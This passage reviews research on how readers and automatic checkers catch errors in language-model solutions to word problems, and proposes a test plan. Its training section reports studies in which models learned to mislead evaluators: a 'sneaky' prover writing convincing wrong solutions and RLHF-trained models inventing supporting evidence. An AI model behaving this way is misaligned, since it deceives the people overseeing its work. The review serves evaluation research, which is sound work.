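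A student who rejected every solution would have judged 90% correctly, which is higher than any group's average. Readers of ordinary text scored 73.5%, which means they accepted between 18% and 29% of the flawed solutions, depending on how they judged the correct one. They made these errors even though all of them had taken mathematics beyond high school and had as much time as they wanted.

Students were significantly more accurate with each interactive format than with ordinary text, but the differences in time were not significant. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, step identification and time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The formats did not differ significantly within any error type, but each student saw only one example of each type, so these tests could easily miss a real difference. Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether some types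 of error are harder to notice than others.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested readers on errors made by language models rather than by researchers. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong, with two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworded GSM8K problems, and from a reading-comprehension test. Students who read ordinary text recognised 79% of the right answers and caught 72% of the wrong ones.

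Other students read answers with coloured highlights that linked facts in the solution to the same facts in the question. They took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 and recognised 84% of the right answers, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones. The true difference in catching errors may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers counted running out of time as rejecting the answer, and the students reading ordinary text, who were slower, probably ran out of time more often.

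Highlights can still raise students' overall accuracy when most answers are right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, these figures imply that students would judge 78% of answers correctly without highlights and 83% with them. But wrong answers that students accept would rise from 1.4% to 2.3% of all answers.

An earlier study of factual claims, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar pattern. Explanations from a language model improved people's judgements overall, but wrong explanations lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

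### Why an outdated quantity is easy to overlook

One wrong answer that students accepted in the highlighting study contains a state-tracking error. A music festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of that, and Arash has 90. The model had to work out how much more Arash needs. It correctly calculated the club's share as 84, then calculated 90 − 84 = 6. Next it subtracted Arash's 90 from the full cost and answered 420 − 90 = 330. It should also have subtracted the club's 84, which leaves 246.

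All of the solution's equations are true, as in the sticker solution, but it is unknown how much this keeps real readers from noticing the error. To measure this, researchers would have to compare two versions of the same solution, one with an outdated quantity and one with a wrong sum. Students in this study also accepted 17 × 241 = 4,100, although the correct product is 4,097, so true equations may make little difference to a hurried reader who doesn't check the sums.

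Readers may also miss these errors because the wrong answers are plausible in size. Arash could well be missing 330 out of 420, and 29 stickers is about as believable as 33. Most readers would probably notice an answer of −1 artists, like the one Llama 3 8B reached in the conference problem. None of these experiments varied how plausible the wrong answer was, so this explanation is conjecture.

To find the error, the reader has to go back to the story and work out which quantities have changed. The evidence that readers struggle with this step is indirect. Students found more errors with the interactive formats of Zhou and colleagues, which kept the problem and a summary of its quantities beside the working. But those formats also changed the layout, the colours and often the pace, so those changes may explain the improvement.

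Highlights make it easier to find a number in the story, but they lowered the share of errors that students caught. One possible reason is that a highlight shows where a number came from but not whether it is still current. In the sticker solution, for example, Leo's 6 would match the 6 in the problem. Highlights may also draw attention away from whatever the model missed. Students also accepted the answer to a reading question in which the model counted only two of a kicker's three fourth-quarter field goals and left the third unhighlighted.

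### How training affects what readers catch

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training continued, the model solved more problems, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

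The solutions had become longer, with several methods for the same problem, and later became largely unintelligible. This result is therefore about confusing text, which is nearly the opposite of a solution that reads smoothly but contains one outdated number.

The researchers' remedy comes closer to that case. They trained a small model, the verifier, to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the prover's latest solutions.

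Over the rounds, contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. GPT-4 rated the later sneaky solutions as sounder on average, although their worst passages still scored very low. The sticker solution fits this pattern, with one bad line among good ones. In one example from the study, the only flaw was a wrong translation of the problem's words into an equation. However, the human test of sneaky solutions was a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. They also rewarded the model for wrong answers, which ordinary training does not do deliberately.

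After training, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as before and more often correct. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. It proposes using a solver, whose only goal is correctness, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The paper proves that in the ideal outcome of its game, the translator's version is both faithful to the solver's work and checkable. This theorem is about models and doesn't show how well people check the rewritten solutions.

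Another risk of training on human approval is that a model can earn approval for answers that merely look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two models with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

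The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward that imitated human judgements. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The programming model's reward imitated the simple tests that people tend to run, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models' accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model made fewer of the common errors that people look for.

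None of these tasks was arithmetic, but the programming result suggests how the same thing could happen with word problems. If raters redo the sums but don't reread the story, training on their approval would discourage arithmetic slips but not the use of outdated quantities. Wen and colleagues did not test this. School problems have answer keys, though, so developers can reward correct answers instead of answers that raters approve.

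### Learners who encounter a chatbot's errors

The people in these checking experiments knew that their job was to judge each answer, whereas learners have other things to do. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants could consult a textbook and search the web, and they received a small bonus for reporting problems with the chatbot's answers.

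Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release about the study, puts participants' chance of reporting an error at about 15%. Those who encountered errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems, while a group with an error-free chatbot solved 60% to 66%. Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed, a method that doesn't work well for beginners. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

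The 15% figure may understate how many errors people noticed, since someone can have doubts without pressing a button. The errors also differ from those in word problems. A learner can check a false statement about statistics against a textbook but has to work out how many stickers Leo has after Maya's gift, though doing so takes no specialist knowledge.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study of mathematics feedback. They gave 252 learners twelve problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. A fourth group received no feedback. Learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

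Even the group whose feedback was always wrong scored significantly higher on the test after the lesson than on the test before it. These learners spent more time and were more confused than those without feedback, and the researchers suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. The study reports no significant improvement for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

These results are compatible with the 15%, because rating a tutor's overall accuracy is easier than finding a particular mistake, especially when every piece of feedback is wrong. A tutor that is nearly always right gives learners much less reason to be suspicious. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) also exposed learners to mathematical errors, using one simulated classmate prone to arithmetic mistakes and another prone to conceptual ones. In one version, a simulated tutor pointed out the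 classmates' mistakes, so the experiment was more about learning from errors than finding them unaided.

Changing the chatbot's style may help. In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors in logic. Fewer learners adopted the chatbot's wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant hedging can make people more careful in general without showing them which answer to doubt.

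Other experiments tested whether people accept a wrong answer when they could think for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles and access to a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives an example of this type: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is 5 minutes, though many people first think of 100. Participants were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers with little scrutiny if they trusted AI more, or if they scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyment of effortful thinking. These puzzles are a kind of word problem, but they are hard because the first answer that comes to mind is tempting, not because a quantity changes.

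*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, participants were right about a third as often as without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The study shows how readily people defer to an answer, but the questions were not arithmetic problems, so it doesn't show how well people check written steps.

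### Errors in everyday use

Field evidence about AI tutors is thin, and most of it covers only the errors that someone noticed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM and could edit its messages before students saw them. Tutors audited its 3,617 drafts and found factual errors in five. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the supervising tutor changed it to 3. The true error rate could be higher than 0.1%, because the audit couldn't count errors that the tutors overlooked.

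Ten of the educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) said they had noticed false statements in a language model's output. Many reduced the risk by reviewing material before giving it to students, and one said they always double-checked because they expected errors. The interviews don't show how many errors such reviews miss. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes mistakes that students would easily notice from wrong explanations in convincing language. The paper predicts that the convincing explanations will do more lasting harm, but it includes no test of this on students.

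*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes chat excerpts in which students caught errors. In one, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, and a student asked whether it should be 12.167. In another, ChatGPT overlooked that the number 6 belonged to both sets in a counting problem, and a student asked whether that affected the answer. ChatGPT immediately conceded both errors. The second more closely resembles a state-tracking error, because the student had to go back to the question to find it rather than redo a sum. Both excerpts were chosen to illustrate successful corrections, so they show that students can catch such errors but not how often they do.

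## Checking the working: methods that find the wrong step

Because readers often miss errors, researchers have developed automatic ways to check a solution. Some methods compare the final answer with a key, some redo the arithmetic, some work through the story independently, and some ask another model to judge the solution. They differ in how much work they take and which errors they miss, and several would accept the sticker solution that halves Leo's outdated count of 6.

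### What the final answer leaves out

Most benchmarks compare only the final number of a solution with a reference answer. For the sticker problem, this shows that the answer is 33, not 29, but it doesn't show which step caused the error.

This kind of scoring also gives full marks to faulty working that ends in the right number. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of mathematics and engineering solutions, includes a solution that uses the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, to calculate its area. The circumference and area are numerically equal when the radius is 2. If a developer rewards such solutions in training, the model may learn the wrong method.

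Estimates of how often models reach correct answers through flawed working vary widely. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), three language models graded every step written by models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The working was flawed in 44% of Mistral 7B's correct answers to GSM8K problems, 59% of Llama 3 8B's and 63% of Qwen2.5 7B's. One flawed solution calculates 15% of 80 as 80 × 0.2 = 12, where two mistakes cancel out.

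These percentages depend on the scoring rule. Each step gets 1 if right, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a solution counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8. One partial flaw is enough to fail a two-step solution, but a six-step solution with one completely wrong step passes. The judges agreed fairly well, though this doesn't show that they were right.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which used stronger models and labels partly from physicists. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. Most of the other errors were side remarks, harmless numerical errors or mistakes that the model later repaired.

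In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer.

### Three checks on the sticker solution

The sticker solution doesn't include the number of stickers Leo has at the end. An added last line with his count would give 6 − 3 = 3 if it still left out Maya's gift, or 6 + 8 − 3 = 11 if it included the gift.

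| Check | Leo ends with 3 | Leo ends with 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Redo every sum | Passes | Passes |
| Add up the final counts, which should make 40 | Fails, since 29 + 3 = 32 | Passes, since 29 + 11 = 40 |
| Recompute both counts after each event | Fails at Leo's gift, which should be 7 | Fails at Leo's gift, which should be 7 |

A calculator check finds nothing wrong because all the equations are true. Such checks take little compute and can be very precise. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a program that recalculates each equation from the numbers displayed and allows for correct rounding. The program raised no false alarms on the 6,875 calculations it read in the reference solutions, but it can't detect a number that doesn't belong in the equation.

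Adding up the final counts shows whether stickers have appeared or vanished, but not whether someone gave away the wrong number. If Leo gives away 3 instead of 7, he keeps 4 too many and Maya gets 4 too few, so the total is still 40. The misreading in which Maya keeps only a third of her stickers also ends with 29 for her and 11 for Leo, so it passes too. The expected total changes if someone in the story loses or destroys stickers.

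Recomputing the counts from the story catches all of these errors and shows where each one occurred. It is also the hardest check to automate, because a program first needs a correct version of the story's events.

### Comparing each step with a generated key

The easiest way to get a correct record of the events is to generate the problem with a program. The program chooses the names and numbers, writes the text, and records every count after each event. A second program then compares the values in the model's solution with this record.

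Panda and colleagues did this with procedures that had no story. Their program uses the first value the model commits to for each step, whether in an equation, a table or a sentence. Lines that only restate the procedure don't count.

The program can reasonably calculate the expected value from either of two starting points. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), which examines how models rewrite equations, uses both. An "anchored" check, the kind that Panda and colleagues used, starts from the values the model last wrote. A "cumulative" check starts from the beginning of the problem and ignores what the model wrote along the way.

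In the sticker solution, the halving of 6 fails both checks. In the anchored check, applying Maya's gift to the model's own opening counts of 24 and 6 gives Leo 14 stickers, not 6. The last step, 26 + 3 = 29, passes the anchored check because it correctly adds the 3 from the earlier mistake, but it fails the cumulative check. A step that fails only the cumulative check has inherited its error, so using both checks separates the original mistake from its consequences.

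Once the templates exist, this method takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on another model's judgement. Its main limitation is that it works only for problems with a key, so it can test a model in advance but can't check the model's answer to a new question from a user. Reading values out of free prose is also error-prone. A program that takes only the first value will count a mistake even if the model corrects it in the next sentence. The method also can't check a count that the solution leaves out, such as Leo's 14.

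### Running the story as a program

For a new question, a model can translate the story into code and let a computer run it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this approach PAL, for program-aided language models. Running the code in a reliable interpreter removes arithmetic slips, but the interpreter will also run a program that misrepresents the story.

This is what the sticker error looks like in Python:

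```
maya, leo = 24, 6
gift = maya / 3
maya = maya - gift
maya = maya + 10
gift_back = leo / 2
leo = leo - gift_back
maya = maya + gift_back
```

The program runs without an error and gives 29. It lacks the line `leo = leo + gift`, just as the written solution lacks 6 + 8 = 14. The omission is easier to find in code, because a reader can look for every line that changes `leo`. A programmer could also prevent it by requiring the model to use a transfer function that subtracts the gift from one person's total and adds it to the other's. The model could still enter the wrong amount or the wrong people.

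Research on a related task suggests that the translation is the harder part. *SemOPT* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest plan that meets certain limits. Of the system's 40 remaining errors, 28 arose in the mathematical formulation and only 3 in the code. These problems are more complicated than school arithmetic, so the proportions may not carry over.

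Models that alternate between prose and code can reintroduce arithmetic errors. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) points out that a model may get a calculation wrong in prose and copy the result into the code as a fixed number. In the sticker problem, a line such as `maya = 26 + 3` would be just as unreliable as the sentence it came from.

Using code takes little extra computation, since the model writes one short program and the computer runs it. But the model has to write usable code, and very small models may not. For example, code hardly helped gemma-2b on the reworded GSM8K problems.

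Comparing the program's answer with the written answer can also reveal errors, but it has the same weakness as repeating the question. A model that leaves out Maya's gift in prose may leave it out again in code.

### Models trained to score steps

A process reward model is a language model trained to evaluate the steps of a solution. It usually gives each step a score based on the problem and the steps before it. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions, to reward good steps in training, or to locate an error by finding the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

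The training requires a label for every step, and having people provide these labels is expensive. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution many times from each step. The step's label is the share of completions that reach the reference answer.

That share measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. Suppose the model that completes the sticker solutions halves Leo's old count of 6 in 60% of its attempts. The correct opening step, which leaves Maya with 16, then gets a label of only 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly mark it as the error. A wrong step can also get a high label if the completing model is good at repairing mistakes.

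Researchers often test these models on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. A checker has to name that step or report that the whole solution is right. The GSM8K part has 400 solutions, about half of which contain an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared many checkers on this part in *GPRM*. The 7-billion-parameter version of Math-Shepherd located only 32% of first errors, though it accepted 92% of the correct solutions. R-PRM, a newer checker of the same size that writes out an analysis before judging, located 72% of first errors.

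Their own scorer, GPRM, also uses the later steps of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. In one comparison, adding the later steps cut the share of cases where the scorer pointed to the wrong place from 38% to 16%. GPRM had the best average of the dedicated scorers across ProcessBench, but its larger version located only 62% of the errors in the GSM8K part, fewer than R-PRM did.

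Later steps help a scorer find an earlier mistake if they expose it. They wouldn't in the sticker solution, because every step after the halving of 6 is consistent with it and no line gives Leo's final count. The scorer would have to connect Leo's gift with Maya's earlier gift. None of these comparisons reports separate results for outdated quantities.

Most of the resources a scorer needs go into training it. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one family of scorers needed 860,000 training examples, and that one method of labelling steps used an estimated 17 billion tokens from a judge model. Scorers also tend to work less well on solutions from models newer than those they learned from. Using labels that are easier to produce doesn't solve the problem, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that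 a scorer trained on automatic labels was very poor at locating errors.

Very small scorers need little compute but check less. Advani trained a classifier with about 300,000 parameters that takes 5 to 10 milliseconds per solution. It reproduced the judge models' verdicts fairly well, but it doesn't recalculate the quantities in the problem. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the text and features such as the number of steps.

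### A second model as judge

A developer can avoid this training by giving the problem and the numbered solution to an ordinary language model and asking it to find the first wrong step. This requires one more response per solution. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a judgement by Qwen3 8B takes about 17 trillion arithmetic operations, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 tokens. Qwen3 14B needs about twice as many, and Qwen3 1.7B about a sixth as many.

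The table gives results for judges and trained scorers on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. The Qwen3 results come from Zhou and colleagues, the DeepSeek result from *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from the GPRM study.

| Checker | Type | First error located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Trained scorer | 32% | 92% |
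| GPRM 14B | Trained scorer | 62% | 93% |
| R-PRM 7B | Trained scorer | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Judge | 18% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | Judge | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | Judge | 61% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 73% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Judge | 81% | 79% |
| o1-mini | Judge | 89% | 98% |

The studies used different prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, located 69% of errors in the other two studies. But the small judges clearly accept too many wrong solutions. If a model solved 90 of 100 problems, Qwen3 8B would locate the error in five or six of the ten wrong solutions and reject about three of the 90 correct ones.

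Zhou and colleagues examined solutions that Qwen3 8B, acting as a judge, had wrongly accepted. The judge often rephrased a faulty step instead of recalculating it. In one example, it accepted a simplification of (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the result is x + 59. Prompting the judge to be more critical raised the share of errors it located on the GSM8K problems from 55% to 59%. A majority vote over four judgements raised it to 63% but took four times the computation. Adjusting the judge's activations to make it stricter or more lenient, depending on the solution, raised it to 64% with about as much computation as a single judgement.

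The stricter prompt mainly increased false alarms from the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. The model located 22% of errors, up from 18%, but accepted only 77% of correct solutions, down from 96%.

Asking a small model to judge its own work is even riskier. In Advani's study, prompts that asked models to criticise their reasoning or verify each step lowered the quality of their working in 78% of conditions. The effects were small to moderate, and the same language-model judges scored the working.

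Wang and colleagues also address the distance between a mistake and the point where it becomes visible. In their method, a judge model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next. The method then tries to repair the likely sources of the error and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. With Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, the method raised the share of errors located in GSM8K solutions from 66% to 77%, while the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 93% to 91%. With DeepSeek V3.2, the method located no more errors than a single overall judgement but accepted 95% of the correct solutions instead of 79%.

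Longer chains remained difficult. On an addition task with adjustable depth, the new method's score fell from 98% at the shallowest level to 57% at the deepest, and a simpler step-by-step method's score fell from 99% to 47%.

### Whether models still struggle to find errors

*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, the 2025 study that found misreadings especially hard to locate, asked six models to name the first wrong step in each of 1,002 incorrect student solutions to GSM8K problems. In some tests the models had help, such as the reference solution or a corrected version of the student's solution that the model had first written using the reference.

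| Model | No help | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45% | 30% | 19% |

Picking a step at random would find the error 18% of the time. Even with the full reference solution, the best models failed to find it in more than a third of cases. One reason is that a reference solution may divide the problem differently. In the study's example, the student takes six steps and the reference takes three, and no intermediate values match until the student's fourth step. A corrected version of the student's solution keeps the student's structure, so the first difference is easier to find.

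Qwen2.5-Math 72B often left the student's error in the "corrected" solution and then added false steps to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the problems well by itself. Across all the models, success at solving a problem was only weakly related to success at locating the error.

*Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025) tests the simpler skill of deciding whether a solution contains any mistake. Its dataset, MWP-MISTAKE, draws on five sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K. A program makes six altered versions of each correct solution by swapping numbers, replacing them, swapping operations, inserting an unrelated step, reordering the steps or deleting one. The dataset also contains wrong solutions by Llama 2 7B, Phi-3-mini and Mixtral, which volunteers checked by hand.

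GPT-4o had the best overall F1 score, 0.87. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the model flags. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.82, Llama 3 8B 0.71 and Llama 2 7B 0.16. On the altered GSM8K solutions, the reasoning model o1 scored 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.85, although both solved nearly all the problems.

These scores are hard to interpret. Six of every seven solutions in the altered part count as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would get an F1 of 0.92, higher than any model in the study, if the score measures how well it finds wrong solutions. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that reordering or deleting steps doesn't introduce an explicit error. A judge loses points for accepting a solution that is shortened but still sound, which may partly explain o1's low score. The smaller o1-mini did very well on ProcessBench, where people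 had marked real errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved nearly all of their GSM8K problems, which came from ProcessBench, but when they asked it to locate errors in solutions, it named the right step in only 4.8% of the flawed ones. GPT-4 did so in 4.7%. Both scores are far worse than random guessing would normally produce, which suggests a systematic problem with the scoring. The answer key numbers the steps from zero, and in one of the study's examples GPT-4 describes the mistake that people had marked but gives a step number one higher. If the models counted from one, most of their correct answers would have been marked wrong.

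The study also reports that the models judged solutions better on problems they could solve. Since the models earned hardly any credit for judging flawed solutions, this may only mean that flawless solutions are more common for easy problems.

The clearest evidence on 2026 models comes from the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. Eight models judged 237 solutions, first without access to the correct answer and then with it.

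| Measure, averaged over eight judges | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions flagged | 62% | 84% |
| Flawless solutions accepted | 66% | 76% |
| First wrong step named exactly | 26% | 38% |

Giving judges the correct answer helped mainly when the solution's own answer was wrong, because they were largely comparing the two answers. In those solutions, the share of errors they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. There was no evidence of improvement on solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, even though the instructions warned that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

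To confirm this, the researchers gave judges a solution's own wrong answer as the official one. The judges flagged these solutions at a rate 66 points lower than when they had the true answer, and well below the rate when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5, the best judge in the study, flagged 83% of these solutions without an answer and only 19% with the false one. Judges can also receive a false answer by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely had a faulty reference answer.

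Models still struggle to find the wrong step, but how much depends on the model and the problem. On school problems, o1-mini located 89% of first errors, and stronger models released since can probably do at least as well, though none of these studies shows it. Small models used as judges still miss many errors on the same problems. On hard physics problems, even frontier models often fail to identify the exact step, partly because the task is ambiguous. When the physicists and a separate panel of language models both identified a step as wrong, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

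### A test plan for a small model

Developers can't rely on GSM8K to measure how often a small model uses outdated quantities, because many of the benchmark's problems hardly change any value. The following design uses generated stories so that a program can check every step. Its numbers are suggestions.

The test problems can come from 50 story templates, each with two to four owners and three to six events. The templates should cover different quantities, such as money, passengers or litres of water. A program keeps the list of events and calculates every count. All values should stay below 100 so that arithmetic slips are rare.

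The program should also calculate the answers that common mistakes would produce and reject any problem where two of them match. In the sticker problem, the outdated 6 and the misreading of "a third" both lead to 29. Changing the starting numbers doesn't help, because the two answers always match when Maya gives away a third and Leo gives away half. Suppose instead that Maya has 24 stickers, gives a quarter of them to Leo, who had 10, and buys 12 more before Leo gives her half of his. The right answer is 38, the outdated count gives 35, and the misreading gives 32.

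**Versions.** Each template needs four versions that differ mainly in how the solver learns Leo's count.

| Version | What the text provides |
|---|---|
| Stated | "Leo, who now has 16 stickers, gives Maya half" |
| Early | Leo's 10 stickers at the start, before Maya's gift |
| Late | Leo's original 10 stickers only after Maya's gift |
| List | The same calculations as numbered steps, without a story |

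If outdated values are the problem, errors should be rare in the stated version and more common in the early and late ones. The list version shows how much of the difficulty comes from the story.

Each template gets ten sets of names and numbers, and all four versions use the same sets. The model solves each problem five times, at the randomness setting that users will have, to show whether it makes the same mistake every time. With 50 templates, that makes 50 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 10,000 solutions, or about 2 million tokens if a solution averages 200.

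The main run should let the model write its working freely, because asking for everyone's count after each event may prevent the errors the test is meant to measure. A separate run can then ask for those counts.

**What to log.** For each step, record the following.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The numbers, their owners and the result | Tells an arithmetic slip from a wrong quantity |
| The expected result from the model's own last counts, and from the true story | Tells a new error from an inherited one |
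| The first value written and any later correction | Shows whether the model recovers |
| The probability of each quantity's tokens | Shows how confident the model was when it chose the number |

For each solution, an evaluator can also log the final answer and the last count in the working, since they may differ. The evaluator can then sort failures by hand into the categories used in *GEMS* (2026). *GEMS* reviewed every GSM8K answer that its software had marked wrong, and separated correct answers that the software failed to read, outputs that ran out of space, and real errors.

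The main measure should be the type and place of the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, notes that a measure based on the first error is less sensitive to length and to errors that carry into later steps than the share of correct steps is. Two people should independently label about 200 solutions, half of which the program passed, and report how often they agree with each other and with the program.

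Like the variants in *GSM-Symbolic*, the 2,500 solutions in each version are not independent tests. If 10% of the solutions in one version contain a state-tracking error, treating them as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point. But if error rates differ between templates with a standard deviation of 15 points, the actual margin is about 4 points.

An analysis can account for this by resampling whole templates 2,000 times, as Długosz and colleagues did, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. Yeadon and colleagues did the same with their physics questions. Adding templates narrows the interval much more than adding repeats.

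The tester chooses one main comparison before running the test, such as the late version against the stated one, and calculates the difference within each template. The tester reports missing answers separately, along with the share of right answers that contain a wrong step. If a version produces no errors, resampling gives a misleading interval of zero width. A cautious upper limit on the error rate is then 3 divided by the number of templates, which here means the model could still make errors on up to about 6% of similar stories.
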